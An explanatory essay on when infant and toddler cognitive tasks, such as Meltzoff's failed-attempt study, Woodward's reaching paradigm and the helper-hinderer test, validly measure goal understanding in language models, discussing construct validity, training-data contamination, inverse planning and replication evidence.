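# When do cognitive tasks designed for children validly measure goal understanding in language models?

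## What it means to understand a goal, and what makes a test of it valid

Goal understanding is the ability to work out, from what an agent does and from its situation, what outcome the agent is trying to bring about. People use it all the time, mostly without noticing. For example, someone who sees a neighbour patting every pocket at the front door infers that the neighbour wants the keys. Developmental psychologists have built tests of this ability for infants and toddlers too young to explain what they think. In one of the best known, which Andrew Meltzoff published in 1995, eighteen-month-olds watched an adult try and fail to do something with an unfamiliar object. When the children got the object, they tended to carry out the action the adult had attempted, though they had never seen anyone complete it.

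Researchers now give versions of these tests to language models. *CogToM* (2026), a large set of test items based on psychological experiments, includes Meltzoff's procedure among its seven tasks on intention, and *BabyReasoningBench* (2026) turns developmental tasks into multiple-choice questions for small models. Frank (2023) gave a good reason for borrowing these tests in *Baby steps in evaluating the capacities of large language models*, where he argued that methods from developmental psychology can help researchers find out what representations a model uses. Many psychologists would credit a toddler who passes Meltzoff's test with some grasp of what the adult wanted. If a model names the right goal after reading a written version of the failed attempt, whether it deserves the same credit depends on how it arrived at the answer.

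A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function whose adjustable numbers determine how it turns input into output. Developers first train it to predict the next piece of text, usually a word or part of a word, in an enormous body of writing from the web, books and journals, adjusting the numbers slightly after each error. They then train it further on example conversations, people's ratings of answers, and problems whose solutions a computer can check. The writing used in the first stage includes research articles, textbooks and lecture notes, and a famous experiment appears in many of them, usually with its result and what it supposedly proves. A large model has very probably encountered Meltzoff's paper or some account of it, whereas an eighteen-month-old has not read it. This presence of test material in the training data, called contamination, is one reason the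 same right answer can mean different things for a child and a model.

### Construct validity

Psychologists faced a version of this problem long ago with tests of personality and intelligence. They cannot measure a person's anxiety directly, so they cannot check an anxiety questionnaire against it. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) gave the classic account of how to validate such tests. It defines a construct as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance". Anxiety and goal understanding are both constructs, while a test score is a count of answers. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports interpreting the score as a measure of the construct.

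Some tests don't need such evidence. An employer hiring typists can give applicants a page to type, because typing is what the employer cares about. But a model's answers to questions about a toddler's toy matter only as a sign of whether it understands goals. There is no agreed outside measure of that understanding to compare the answers with, so the evidence has to be indirect.

Cronbach and Meehl describe several kinds of evidence that a test measures its construct. Groups that ought to differ in the construct should differ on the test, as churchgoers and non-churchgoers did on an early scale of attitudes to the church. But the correlation can be too high. An intelligence item that correlated 0.95 with age among schoolchildren would be suspect, since it would measure little except age. Scores should also correlate with scores on other tests of the same construct, and not with scores on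 tests of something else. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), which applies these ideas to benchmarks (standard question sets used to compare language models), calls the first of these convergent validity and the second discriminant validity. It also lists content validity, which is whether the items cover every important aspect of the construct, and face validity, which is whether the test looks right. A task from infant research has high face validity but may have none of the other kinds.

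The pattern of answers within a test can also be evidence against its validity. Scores on one test of how well students interpret data turned out to depend heavily on a habit of choosing "probably true" over "certainly true", whatever the item was about. A language model's tendency to choose the first option would distort its score on a multiple-choice test of goals in much the same way. Watching people take a test can also reveal problems with it. If students who fail a mathematics test have mostly misread the questions, their low scores are weak evidence of how well they know mathematics.

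The 1955 paper's discussion of coaching bears most directly on language models. If coaching improves a pupil's schoolwork as well as their test score, the test still measures intellectual functioning, but if only the score rises, the test measures it poorly. A model trained on descriptions of an experiment is like a coached pupil, so researchers need to test whether what it learned extends to agents and situations that the descriptions do not mention.

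Cronbach and Meehl insisted that validity comes in degrees, and they showed how to put bounds on it. Suppose a test is meant to measure creativity, defined as something independent of knowledge. If the test correlates 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge, then at least 0.40², or 16 per cent, of the reliable variation in its scores is unrelated to creativity. If it also correlates 0.60 with performance on a laboratory problem that requires some creativity, then 0.60², or 36 per cent, is a tentative lower bound on the share due to creativity. That share would then lie between 36 and 84 per cent. Few tests of goal understanding have been analysed even this roughly. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) observes that AI researchers usually report a benchmark result as if it were the capability.

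A test that is valid for children may not be valid for language models. The definition of a construct quoted above refers to an attribute of people, and the evidence for a toddler's test comes from toddlers, so it rules out only the rival explanations that are plausible for toddlers. *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, an essay based on a keynote lecture at the 2025 NeurIPS machine-learning conference, makes this point about IQ tests and medical licensing exams. Even when such a test is reasonably valid for humans, it can rest on assumptions that fail for systems that memorise, piece answers together from similar questions, or exploit accidental patterns in the items in very unhuman ways. Validity therefore belongs to a particular interpretation of a score from a particular kind of subject, and anyone who moves a test from children to models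 has to argue for its validity again.

Both sides of that argument first need to mean the same thing by the construct. Cronbach and Meehl hold that a construct gets its meaning from its place in a "nomological network", the web of laws that connect it to other constructs and to things we can observe. In their example, one psychologist takes aggressiveness to mean open assault and another includes repressed hostility, so the same evidence can convince the second that a test measures aggressiveness and the first that it does not. People could disagree in the same way about "understanding a goal", which is at least as loose a term.

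### Four things that "understanding a goal" can mean

In the least demanding sense, understanding a goal means expecting a familiar action to go as it usually does. An observer who has seen a man fill the coffee machine from the tap every morning expects him to walk to the tap when he picks up the jug. Csibra and Gergely (2007), in *'Obsessed with goals'*, trace such expectations to stored links between actions and their effects. These links work well for routines but fail when circumstances change. If the water is off, an observer who has only the links will still expect the man to go to the tap, and will not think of the bottle of mineral water on the counter. The links also give the observer no way to tell which of an action's past effects is the goal. Running has often made people sweat, but someone who sprints towards a bus stop is presumably trying to catch the bus.

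In a more demanding sense, understanding a goal means treating an action as an efficient means to an outcome. György Gergely and Gergely Csibra call this the teleological stance. Their theory relates an action, the end state it leads to, and the physical circumstances through the principle of rational action, under which an end state explains an action only if the action looks like the most justifiable way of reaching that state in the circumstances (Csibra and Gergely, 1998, *The teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations*). The standard illustration is a cartoon in which a small circle jumps over a block to get to a large circle. The jump makes sense because the block is in the way, so an observer should expect a straight path once the block is removed. Infants of nine and twelve months looked longer when the circle kept jumping with no block there, as if they found this unexpected.

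The three elements constrain one another, which gives the theory its predictive power. An observer can infer the goal from the action and the circumstances, even if the agent never reaches it. An observer who knows the goal and the circumstances can predict a new action, and one who sees an action and its end state can infer a hidden obstacle. Csibra (2003), in *Teleological and referential understanding of action in infancy*, offers an everyday way to check whether an action counts as a means, which is to ask whether we would still expect it if the goal did not require it. Pulling a cork is a means of getting at wine, since we would not expect anyone to uncork an empty bottle. A subject that takes the teleological stance should therefore change its prediction when the circumstances change, and should hesitate to attribute a goal to an action that the circumstances do not justify.

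None of this requires the subject to think about minds. The 1998 paper opens by asking why the chicken crossed the road and gives two answers: to get to the other side, and because it wanted to be on the other side. The first cites a future state of the world, while the second attributes a representation of that state to the chicken before it crosses. To give the second answer, an observer must see what outcome would justify the action and then attribute that outcome to the agent as a desire and the relevant facts as beliefs. *Teleological reasoning in infancy* (2003) proposes that one-year-olds reason about actions without attributing these mental states, and that the same principle of rationality later guides their thinking about mental states.

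A third meaning of "understanding a goal" is attributing an intention to a mind. This shows in an observer's behaviour when the agent they are watching is wrong about the world or is pretending. Suppose a woman wants the biscuits she left in the cupboard, but her son has moved them to a drawer without her knowing. An observer who considers only her goal and where the biscuits are will predict that she goes to the drawer, while one who ascribes a belief to her will predict the cupboard. The second observer also knows that telling her about the drawer will change where she goes.

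Csibra and Gergely take seriously the opposing view, that an infant's nonverbal grasp of "in order to" is an abbreviated attribution of desire. If goal reasoning requires mind reading, any subject should have both abilities or neither. Many autistic children have specific difficulty with tests of belief, so on the opposing view they should also fail the test with the jumping circle. Csibra and Gergely expected them to pass, though nobody had yet run the study. The vocabulary of a language model's answers does very little to settle whether the model is attributing desires. English speakers ordinarily explain actions with "wants" and "is trying to" whether or not they have any theory of minds, and a model that has learned ordinary English will do the same.

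Understanding a goal can also mean using it once it has been inferred. Csibra and Gergely distinguish reasoning from an action to its goal from reasoning from a goal to the actions that would serve it. Someone who has concluded that a friend is making coffee can anticipate each step, notice when the friend reaches for the tea bags, and either revise the conclusion or point out the mistake. Helping also depends on this second kind of reasoning. A failure to help is hard to interpret because the helper must know both the goal and what would advance it. A subject may have inferred the goal correctly but not known how the coffee machine works. Conversely, a model may name a goal when asked but not use it when choosing an action.

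A test can be valid for one of these meanings but not for another. In a 1998 experiment, Amanda Woodward showed infants a hand that repeatedly grasped one of two toys. She then swapped the toys, and six-month-olds looked longer when the hand went to the old place and took the new toy. This is good evidence that infants link the grasp with the toy more than with its location. Csibra points out that it does not show that they see the hand as reaching in order to get the toy, since infants who merely told the end states apart would look the same way. The experiment is therefore a good test of whether infants expect the familiar, but an incomplete test of the teleological stance. Goal understanding, as defined at the outset, includes the agent's situation, so continuing a familiar pattern is not enough for it. That definition leaves open whether the subject attributes a mind to the agent.

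### Goal inference as inverse planning

Inferring a goal from an action is what mathematicians call an inverse problem, one in which many different causes could have produced what one observes. A friend who pours water into a cup may be filling the cup, emptying the bottle, cooling the cup or measuring the water, and nothing in the pouring says which. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, put the solution into exact form. An agent that plans goes from a goal to actions. An observer runs the plan backwards, using Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence:

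P(goal | action) ∝ P(action | goal) × P(goal)

The left side, the posterior, is the probability of a goal after the observer has seen the action. P(goal), the prior, is the probability of the goal before the action. P(action | goal), the likelihood, is the probability that an agent with that goal would act in this way. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so one multiplies the prior by the likelihood for every candidate goal and then scales the results to add up to one. In the full version, every term also depends on the environment. The likelihood expresses the principle of rational action as a probability, using a model of planning in which agents tend to choose efficient routes to their goals but sometimes do not.

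Now suppose Dana makes coffee on nine mornings out of ten and tea on the tenth, so the prior is 0.9 for coffee and 0.1 for tea. Dana fills the kettle, which is equally likely under either goal. Both products shrink by the same factor, and the posterior for coffee stays at 0.9. An observer who watched Dana closely and one who did not watch at all would both answer coffee, and both would usually be right.

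On another morning Dana reaches for the tea bags. Suppose the probability of this is 0.05 if Dana wants coffee (perhaps the box is in the way) and 0.95 if Dana wants tea. The product for coffee is 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045, and for tea it is 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.095. Dividing 0.095 by the sum of the two, 0.14, gives a probability of about 0.68 that Dana wants tea, up from 0.1. An observer who ignored the action would still think coffee more likely.

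| What Dana does | Prior for tea | Likelihood under coffee | Likelihood under tea | Posterior for tea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fills the kettle | 0.10 | equal | equal | 0.10 |
| Reaches for the tea bags | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.68 |
| Reaches for the tea bags, but almost never drinks tea | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.16 |

Only the tea bags test whether a model can infer a goal from an action. Common goals appear often in text, so a language model knows a great deal about which goals are common and can pass the kettle item on that knowledge alone. If the usual goal is the answer to ninety items in a test of a hundred, a model that ignores every action and always picks the usual goal scores 90 per cent. Item writers can also set the wrong answer key if they ignore how common each goal is. In the bottom row of the table, the action favours tea by nineteen to one, but coffee is still the better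 answer, so a key with "tea" as the answer would mark correct reasoning wrong. With these likelihoods, tea is the better answer only when the prior for coffee is below 0.95.

The key also shouldn't treat 0.68 as certainty. In *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) had 117 people rate 30 items from each of nine benchmarks, two of which test reasoning about other minds. On average, participants agreed with the benchmark's official answer in only 69.7 per cent of trials, and they often gave graded ratings to items for which the key allowed one label. Evidence about goals often leaves real doubt, so it seems safer to collect human judgments on the same items and compare a model's answers with the distribution of those judgments.

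The kettle example also shows why one success can have two explanations. A rich interpretation credits the subject with a grasp of goals or other mental states, while a lean interpretation relies on something simpler, such as an association, a learned rule about behaviour or a surface cue. Psychologists have argued over the two for decades, most persistently about chimpanzees.

Baker and colleagues found that a simple heuristic can predict even adults' judgments about goals almost as well as a model of goal inference. Sixteen participants watched a dot move through a simple maze with three marked goals, A, B and C, and rated at various points how likely each goal was. The researchers compared these ratings with the predictions of several models. The best inverse-planning model, which allowed the dot's goal to change occasionally, correlated 0.97 with people's ratings. A crude heuristic that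 took the goal to be whatever the dot had just moved towards correlated 0.96.

The two accounts made nearly the same predictions on most trials. They differed on a small set of trials in which a wall had a gap in it and the dot went around the wall. The dot's latest step then fitted A and B equally well, but a dot heading for B would have had a shorter route through the gap. People took this into account and rated A almost twice as likely as B, while the heuristic rated them about equal. The overall correlations alone would have given an evaluator little reason to prefer one account of what people were doing.

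The gap in the wall is part of the environment. The more recent *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2025) varied the environment by changing only the written rules and keeping the pictures the same. In its mazes, a player collects coloured keys to open doors and reach a gem. In one version a key opens a single door of its own colour, in another it opens every door of that colour, and in a third it opens only a door of a different colour. A detour to fetch a second key can therefore suggest which gem the player wants under one rule but serve no purpose under another. Large general-purpose models of the time, including OpenAI's o3, often failed to combine the rule with the picture and matched human ratings unevenly. A system that used a smaller model to translate the words and pictures into symbols, then ran inverse planning on the symbols, matched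 people more closely.

Asking people to predict an agent's route separated the accounts much more than asking them to name its goal had. In another of the 2009 experiments, 23 people saw an agent reach its goal by one or more complete paths, some of which bent towards the same midpoint from different starting places. They then judged which of two routes the agent would take from a new start. Their answers had a correlation of 0.96 with those of a model that could represent a stop along the way, and 0.54 with those of the latest-move heuristic, which had been extended so that it could make predictions.

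## Infant tests based on looking and choosing

A six-month-old cannot rate how likely a goal is or say which route an agent will take next, so researchers have to infer how infants understand actions from things infants already do. The two most useful have been looking at events and reaching for toys. Before giving a test of this kind to a language model, an evaluator should find out how well the test measures goal understanding in infants. The evidence is fairly good for some of these tests, but it is now weak for one of the most famous.

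### Habituation and violation of expectation

Looking-time tests rely on infants getting bored. An experimenter shows an infant the same event repeatedly, and the infant looks at it for less and less time, a decline called habituation. The experimenter then changes the event and times how long the infant looks at the new version. If the infant looks longer again, it has noticed the change.

*Infants rationally infer the goals of other people's reaches* (Woo, Liu and Spelke, 2023) used a typical procedure with three-month-olds. Each infant watched an actor on a screen reach for one of two objects, a teddy bear or a ball. A trial ended when the infant had looked away for two seconds in a row, or after 45 seconds. The experimenters repeated the event until the infant's looking on three consecutive trials had dropped to half of what it was on the first three, or until the twelfth trial. The objects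 then swapped places, and the infant saw the new arrangement once with nobody reaching. In six test trials, the actor reached alternately for the same object in its new place and for the other object in the old place. The person timing the looks could see only the infant's face and did not know which event was on the screen.

Violation of expectation is one way to interpret such a test. The researcher assumes that the infant expects the agent to act in a certain way and will look longer at an event that breaks this expectation. In a good design, the unexpected event is also the one that looks most like what the infant has already seen, so a preference for novelty cannot explain why infants look longer at it.

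Still, looking time measures attention, and "surprise" is an interpretation of it. In a 1998 article asking who had "put the cog in infant cognition", the psychologist Marshall Haith complained that rich interpretations had come to dominate the field when much simpler mechanisms could explain many of the results. *Social Evaluation or Simple Association?* (Scarf, Imuta and colleagues, 2012) recounts Elizabeth Spelke's reply that anyone who appeals to a sensory or motor process must provide evidence for it too, and that no hypothesis should count as guilty until proven innocent. Later, in a dispute about whether infants understand beliefs, Josef Perner and Ted Ruffman suggested that infants may have learned rules about behaviour, for example that people look for a thing where they last saw it, without understanding what goes on in people's minds.

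### A hand and two toys

Woodward (1998), in *Infants selectively encode the goal object of an actor's reach*, used a design that separates expectation from novelty. In her experiment with a hand and two toys, infants looked longer at a reach that repeated the familiar arm movement and differed only in which toy the hand reached for.

A simpler explanation is that the hand may have drawn the infants' eyes to the bear, so that they got used to the bear and regained interest when the hand landed on the ball. In Woodward's control condition, a rod or a mechanical claw replaced the hand. These should direct attention to a toy about as well as a hand does, but infants who saw them did not show the same pattern, which counts against this explanation. But a rod differs from a hand in many ways, and infants have watched hands pick things up all their lives. Woodward published a tighter control in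 1999, in which the back of a hand dropped onto the toy as if by accident. Infants of five and nine months did not treat the toy as the goal of that movement.

Many laboratories have since repeated the basic result. Feiman, Carey and Cushman (2015) list versions in which the agent picks up the object and others in which the whole agent moves to it. In another variation, where the agent could not see the second toy during the early reaches, six-month-olds did not expect the agent to stick with the first toy once both were in view. This makes sense because reaching for the only visible toy is little evidence of preferring it.

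Three-month-olds, who cannot yet reach for things themselves, look equally at both test events. Some psychologists have concluded that infants learn about other people's goals by acting themselves. They point to three-month-olds who practised picking up toys with Velcro "sticky mittens" and afterwards expected an actor to reach for the same toy. Woo and colleagues suspected that three-month-olds look equally because of the display. In Woodward's design the hand goes to the same toy in the same place every time, so an infant cannot tell from the reaches whether the actor is after the toy or the place. Older infants may assume that people usually reach for objects, but three-month-olds may not have learned this yet.

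The researchers therefore varied what the actor did before the test. The table gives average looking times in seconds for the two kinds of test event. The first group watched in a laboratory, while the others watched at home over video calls and looked for less time overall.

| What the infants saw first | Infants | Contact with a different object | Contact at a different place |
|---|---|---|---|
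| Reaches for one object in one place | 20 | 22.0 | 22.0 |
| Reaches for one object in two places | 24 | 13.2 | 9.5 |
| Reaches to one place for two objects | 24 | 7.3 | 13.2 |
| The same, but the actor sits elsewhere at test | 24 | 9.3 | 15.0 |
| An arm falls on one object in two places | 24 | 11.4 | 11.6 |

Infants who had seen the actor reach for one object in different places looked longer when he reached for a different object. Those who had seen him reach to one place, regardless of which object was there, looked longer when he reached somewhere else. When the actor changed seats, his arm took a different path and he sometimes used the other hand. Infants still expected him to reach to the old place, so they had evidently learned more than a particular arm movement.

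These results are hard to explain by a general interest in toys, but they fit a lean account in which infants register whatever stays constant about an event and notice when it changes. To test something close to this account, the researchers showed another group an arm falling passively onto the same object in two places, with the same bell and colour change on contact. The actor looked away, and the back of his hand touched the object. The object was as constant as before, but infants looked equally at both test events. Gaze, manner of movement and part of the hand all changed together, so the experiment does not show which of them infants rely on.

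Looking times varied widely around these averages. In the group that looked 3.7 seconds longer at the reach for a different object, looking times had a standard deviation of about 16 seconds. Results like these are evidence about infants as a group and cannot show whether a particular infant passed, so they do not provide a pass mark for language models.

Woodward's original display also makes a poor test item for a model, although researchers have adapted it into text and into videos for machines, such as those in the Baby Intuitions Benchmark. The actor always reaches for the same toy in the same place, so the reaches fit an object goal and a place goal equally well. The answer then depends on the prior, and a model that expects the hand to follow the toy may know only that people usually reach for objects. In two other displays, the actor reaches either for the same toy in different places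 or for different toys in the same place. These displays have opposite answers, so a model has to use what the actor did to get both right.

### A jump with nothing to jump over

The cartoon of the jumping circle comes closer to testing goal understanding as defined at the outset, because the agent's situation changes and the right expectation changes with it. Infants had never seen the circle take the straight path, so if they were responding only to novelty, they should have looked longer at that path once the block was gone. Instead, they looked longer at the old jump. Csibra claims this effect only for nine- and twelve-month-olds, although six-month-olds watched the same events.

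A control condition tested whether infants just enjoy watching things jump. In this condition the block stood behind the moving circle, so the jump served no purpose from the start. These infants saw the same two test events and did not look longer at the jump.

The original report, *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age* (1995), concluded that 12-month-olds can evaluate whether an agent's action is rational. It considered this ability a requirement for the intentional stance, which means explaining behaviour by beliefs and desires. By 1998, two of its four authors, Gergely and Csibra, had moved to the view in *Teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations* that infants can interpret actions without attributing mental states. The infants' looking times are compatible with both views.

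A follower of Perner and Ruffman could explain this result by a learned rule, such as "things go straight when nothing is in the way". An infant with this rule would find the needless jump odd, and infants in the control condition would already have learned that this circle is an exception. Such a rule has difficulty explaining a 2019 experiment by Liu and colleagues, which Woo and colleagues describe. Three-month-olds watched a person reach over a barrier and touch a ball, which changed colour and made a sound. When the barrier was gone, they expected a direct reach. Other infants, who saw the hand stop short of the ball and the ball light up by itself, did not. A general rule about straight paths would lead both groups to expect a direct reach.

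Infants also judge efficiency in ordinary human actions. In a study by Woodward and Jessica Sommerville, twelve-month-olds saw a hand touch one of two transparent boxes, open it and take out the toy inside. The toys then swapped boxes. Infants looked longer when the hand touched the same box as before, which now held the other toy. A control group watched the same hand movements with the toys standing in front of the boxes, so opening a box did not help anyone get a toy. Those infants had no particular expectation about which box the hand would touch.

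In all these displays the infants see the agent succeed, so they might merely connect an action with the result that usually follows. Csibra and his colleagues therefore showed twelve-month-olds a chase without its result. A small ball slipped through a narrow gap between two barriers, and a large ball following it went around and continued in the same direction until both had left the screen. The experimenters then widened the gap for one group, and these infants looked longer when the large ball made its old detour than when it went through. Another group saw the small ball stop, and they looked longer when the large ball ran past the small one than when it stopped beside it. The infants had never seen the large ball catch anything before these tests, so they must have worked out the goal from the pursuit and the obstacles. Laura Wagner and Susan Carey soon replicated the finding.

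A single expectation, that agents take efficient means to their ends, predicts the results for the jump, the boxes and the chase. Separate rules of behaviour could also explain them, but each new experiment would need another rule. This makes it reasonable to treat the barrier tests as measures of goal understanding in infants from about nine months.

Infants do not acquire all of this at once, so age matters. *Infants and toddlers leverage their understanding of action goals to evaluate agents* (Woo, 2023) reviews evidence that infants of five to ten months can infer the goal of a direct reach. When an actor opens a box with a toy in it, older infants and toddlers infer that the actor wants the toy, but younger infants do not. Infants' own behaviour develops in parallel. Young infants who are strong enough to pull a blanket towards them do not do so when a toy they want is on it. If someone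 describes a model as having the goal understanding of an infant, it is worth asking which test and what age they mean.

### Helpers and hinderers

*Social evaluation by preverbal infants*, by Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom (2007), describes the best-known test based on choosing. Infants watched wooden shapes with googly eyes. One shape, the climber, tried to get up a hill and slid back down. On a later attempt, either a helper pushed the climber to the top from below, or a hinderer pushed it to the bottom from above. After seeing both versions, the infant could reach for the helper or the hinderer.

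Most infants took the helper, at both six and ten months of age. They also preferred the helper to a neutral shape, and the neutral shape to the hinderer. The researchers ran control conditions to test simpler explanations, such as a liking for upward movement, and found no clear preference in them. They concluded that infants evaluate individuals by how they treat others, and suggested that this capacity may be a foundation for moral thought.

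Scarf and colleagues watched the videos and noticed something else. When the climber reached the top with the helper's assistance, it bounced up and down. It did not bounce after the hinderer had pushed it down. Infants might have liked the bouncing and picked whichever shape they associated with it. The two accounts make different predictions if the bounce moves, so the researchers showed three groups of sixteen ten-month-olds different versions:

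- When the climber bounced only at the top, 12 of 16 infants chose the helper.
- When it bounced only at the bottom, 12 of 16 chose the hinderer.
- When it bounced in both places, the infants split evenly.

Parents closed their eyes while the infant chose, and the experimenter holding the tray did not know which shape was which. In a separate experiment with no bouncing, seven of eight infants preferred a neutral shape to the helper. Scarf and colleagues suggested that infants dislike seeing one shape bump into another.

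The samples are small, and each result on its own is weaker than it looks. The researchers used one-tailed tests, which count only outcomes in the predicted direction. If infants choose at random, the probability that at least 12 of 16 pick the predicted shape is 0.038. Counting equally lopsided outcomes in either direction doubles this to 0.077, which is above psychology's usual threshold of 0.05. The comparison between groups is more convincing. Twelve infants chose the helper when the bounce was at the top, and four did when it was at the bottom. Random choice would produce a difference this large about once in eighty tries.

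The lean account also had to explain results from younger infants. Hamlin and colleagues had found that three-month-olds looked at a neutral shape for 12.3 seconds and at the hinderer for 2.9, but showed no preference between the helper and the neutral shape. Scarf and colleagues suggested that infants this young may care less about bouncing, or may have trouble telling it from a collision. Either is possible, but they had tested neither, so Spelke's demand for evidence applies to them as well.

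Hamlin (2015), in *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants*, replied that infants can recognise helping only if they see that the climber is trying to get somewhere. Small differences in how Scarf and colleagues staged the story might have hidden that goal, which would explain why the preference for the helper disappeared. Hamlin ran two experiments that compared the effect of the bouncing with that of a cue to the climber's goal, whether it gazed towards the top of the hill. The infants' choices supported the social account.

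In 2024 ManyBabies, a network of laboratories that run the same infant experiments together, published a replication from 37 laboratories with many more infants than any earlier study. Infants showed no significant preference for the helper over the hinderer, as *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* recounts. A small preference might still exist, and small studies are bad at detecting one. If 60 per cent of infants favoured the helper, twelve or more in a group of sixteen would choose it only about one time in six. But the original experiments suggested that nearly every infant prefers the helper, and a large replication should have easily detected a preference that strong.

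If a language model reads the story of the hill and picks the helper, its choice agrees with the infants tested in 2007 but not with those tested in 2024. The model may be reproducing a famous published finding that infants do not reliably show, so it would be unfair to say that it passed a test that infants pass. An evaluator might still be able to use the story by comparing the model's answers with those of adults, who readily see that the climber wants to get to the top. The case for the item's validity would then rest on the evidence from adults.

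A preference for helpers would be an indirect measure of goal understanding even if every infant had it. To choose the helper for the intended reason, a subject has to work out what the climber is trying to do, see that the push served that goal, and favour those who help. An infant who understands the goal and the push but doesn't favour helpers will choose at random, so the failed replication is only weak evidence that infants miss the climber's goal. An infant who likes watching the climber bounce can also choose the helper without noticing any goal.

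Language models may use a different shortcut. The people whose ratings help train them presumably approve of kindness, so a model could choose any character that a story calls a helper. A more direct test of whether the model understood the goal would be to ask it what the circle was trying to do, using a version of the story that never includes the word "help".

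## Tests in which children complete, copy or assist an action

An infant who has to reach for one of two wooden shapes will pick the helper half the time by chance alone. Chance matters much less when an experimenter hands a toddler an unfamiliar object and waits, because the toddler can bang, chew, throw or ignore it. By eighteen months, most children are good enough with their hands for researchers to treat what they do with an object as an answer. But such a test also requires dexterity and willingness, so a toddler who knows exactly what an adult was trying to do may still fail it.

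### Trying and failing

The failed-attempt task mentioned at the start comes from Meltzoff's *Understanding the Intentions of Others* (1995). Meltzoff built five objects that no child could have seen before. One was a dumbbell of two wooden cubes on plastic tubes that could be pulled apart with a firm tug. Another was a box with a recessed button that sounded a buzzer, and a small stick for pressing it. The others were a nylon loop with a prong to hang it on, a string of beads with a cylinder to drop them into, and a plastic square with a hole that fitted over a peg.

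Forty children, all within a week or so of eighteen months old, sat on a parent's lap across the table from the experimenter. Each child belonged to one of four groups of ten:

- In the full demonstration, the experimenter performed the target act three times, for example by pulling the dumbbell apart.
- In the failed attempt, he tried three times and never succeeded. His hand slipped off the end of the dumbbell, the stick came down beside the button, and the loop fell to the table next to the prong. He said nothing about failing and did not look disappointed.
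- In the adult-manipulation condition, he handled the objects for just as long without performing or attempting the target act. He pushed the ends of the dumbbell inwards, for instance, or slid the loop along the top of the screen that held the prong.
- In the baseline condition, he simply gave the child the objects.

The child then had twenty seconds with each object. The person who scored the videos saw only these periods, and so could not tell which group a child was in. The table gives the average number of target acts and, for each object, how many of the ten children produced the act.

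| What the child saw | Mean target acts (out of 5) | Dumbbell | Box | Loop | Beads | Square |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full demonstration | 3.8 | 10 | 9 | 7 | 8 | 4 |
| Failed attempt | 4.0 | 8 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 5 |
| Adult manipulation | 1.0 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Baseline | 1.2 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 |

Children who saw only failures did as well as children who saw the completed act, and were nearly as quick, averaging about five seconds compared with four. Practice does not explain this, since eight of the ten children in each of these groups produced the target act with the first object, compared with five of the twenty in the control groups. The square was hard for all the children, and most of those who had seen it go over the peg still couldn't do it, which Meltzoff attributed to clumsy fingers.

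The baseline condition controls for the possibility that toddlers would do these things anyway, since it is fairly obvious what to do with a peg and a hole. The adult-manipulation condition controls for the possibility that toddlers are keener to play with things an adult has just handled. It was also useful in a way Meltzoff had not planned. Nine of the ten children in this group copied at least one of the adult's pointless actions, such as straining to push the dumbbell inwards, while only two of the other thirty children did anything similar, so toddlers of this age will evidently copy an action that achieves nothing. The children in the failed-attempt group could therefore have copied the misses, but they did what the adult had failed to do.

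Continuing the pattern of misses would not have led the children to hit the button. The stick came down to the left of the button, then to the right, then too high, so the natural continuation would have been a miss that was too low.

Meltzoff ran a second experiment to find out whether the movements alone were enough to suggest pulling the dumbbell apart. Thirty children watched a woman try to pull it apart, and thirty watched a device with two mechanical arms make the same motions. Its pincers gripped the cubes, moved outwards and slipped off, closing as fingers would. Both groups watched for more than 98 per cent of the time and showed no sign of fear. Afterwards, 18 of the 30 children in the woman's group pulled the dumbbell apart, compared with 3 of the 30 in the machine's group.

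This makes it hard to argue that the path of the movement alone was enough. It is weaker evidence about what the person added, because children may copy people more readily than machines, whatever they understand about either, and because the experiment used only one of the five objects.

Meltzoff distinguished the end state of a physical pattern, the goal of an act, and an intention in somebody's mind. He thought his results showed that the children understood more than a physical pattern, but could not show whether they attributed a mental state or recognized only the goal. Recognizing the goal is enough for goal understanding as defined at the outset.

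### What the objects give away

An adult who fails to put a string of beads into a cylinder still shows a child a good deal about the two objects. In Meltzoff's failed-attempt condition, the beads crossed the rim of the cylinder before they fell, while in the adult-manipulation condition they dropped to the table ten centimetres away. Huang, Heyes and Charman (2002), in *Infants' Behavioral Reenactment of "Failed Attempts"*, argued that this difference might explain the result without reference to the adult's intentions.

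They had two simpler processes in mind. In stimulus enhancement, someone's behaviour draws the observer's attention to part of an object, and the observer then handles that part. In emulation learning, the observer learns what the objects can do but nothing about the person. Psychologists call the uses that an object's form makes possible its affordances. A child who has noticed that beads fit into a cylinder has learned an affordance, and can act on it without considering what the adult wanted.

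The researchers copied Meltzoff's objects and added two conditions. In the emulation-learning condition, infants saw the objects in their starting state for ten seconds. The experimenter then put up a cardboard screen, performed the target act behind it, and took the screen away to reveal the result. Infants saw the loop hanging on the prong, for example, but never saw anyone put it there. In the spatial-contiguity condition, the experimenter held the two parts about a centimetre from each other for ten seconds and then put them back. (The dumbbell starts out in one piece, so in this case he just held it.)

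The researchers ran two experiments, one with 19-month-olds and one with 17-month-olds, each with four groups of ten. Like Meltzoff, they counted target acts within twenty seconds. They also noted whether the target act was the first thing the infant did. The figures below are percentages of trials.

| What the infant saw | 19 months, within 20 seconds | 19 months, first action | 17 months, within 20 seconds | 17 months, first action |
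|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full demonstration | 76 | 60 | 70 | 62 |
| Failed attempt | 54 | 32 | 44 | 24 |
| Start and end states only | 48 | 26 | 39 | 16 |
| Parts held close together | – | – | 48 | 28 |
| Adult manipulation | 25 | 12 | – | – |

Infants who watched failed attempts did no better than infants who had seen only the start and the end, or the parts held close together. Some infants in the emulation-learning condition found their own way to work the box, pressing the button with a finger. They had heard the buzzer from behind the screen but had not seen the stick used.

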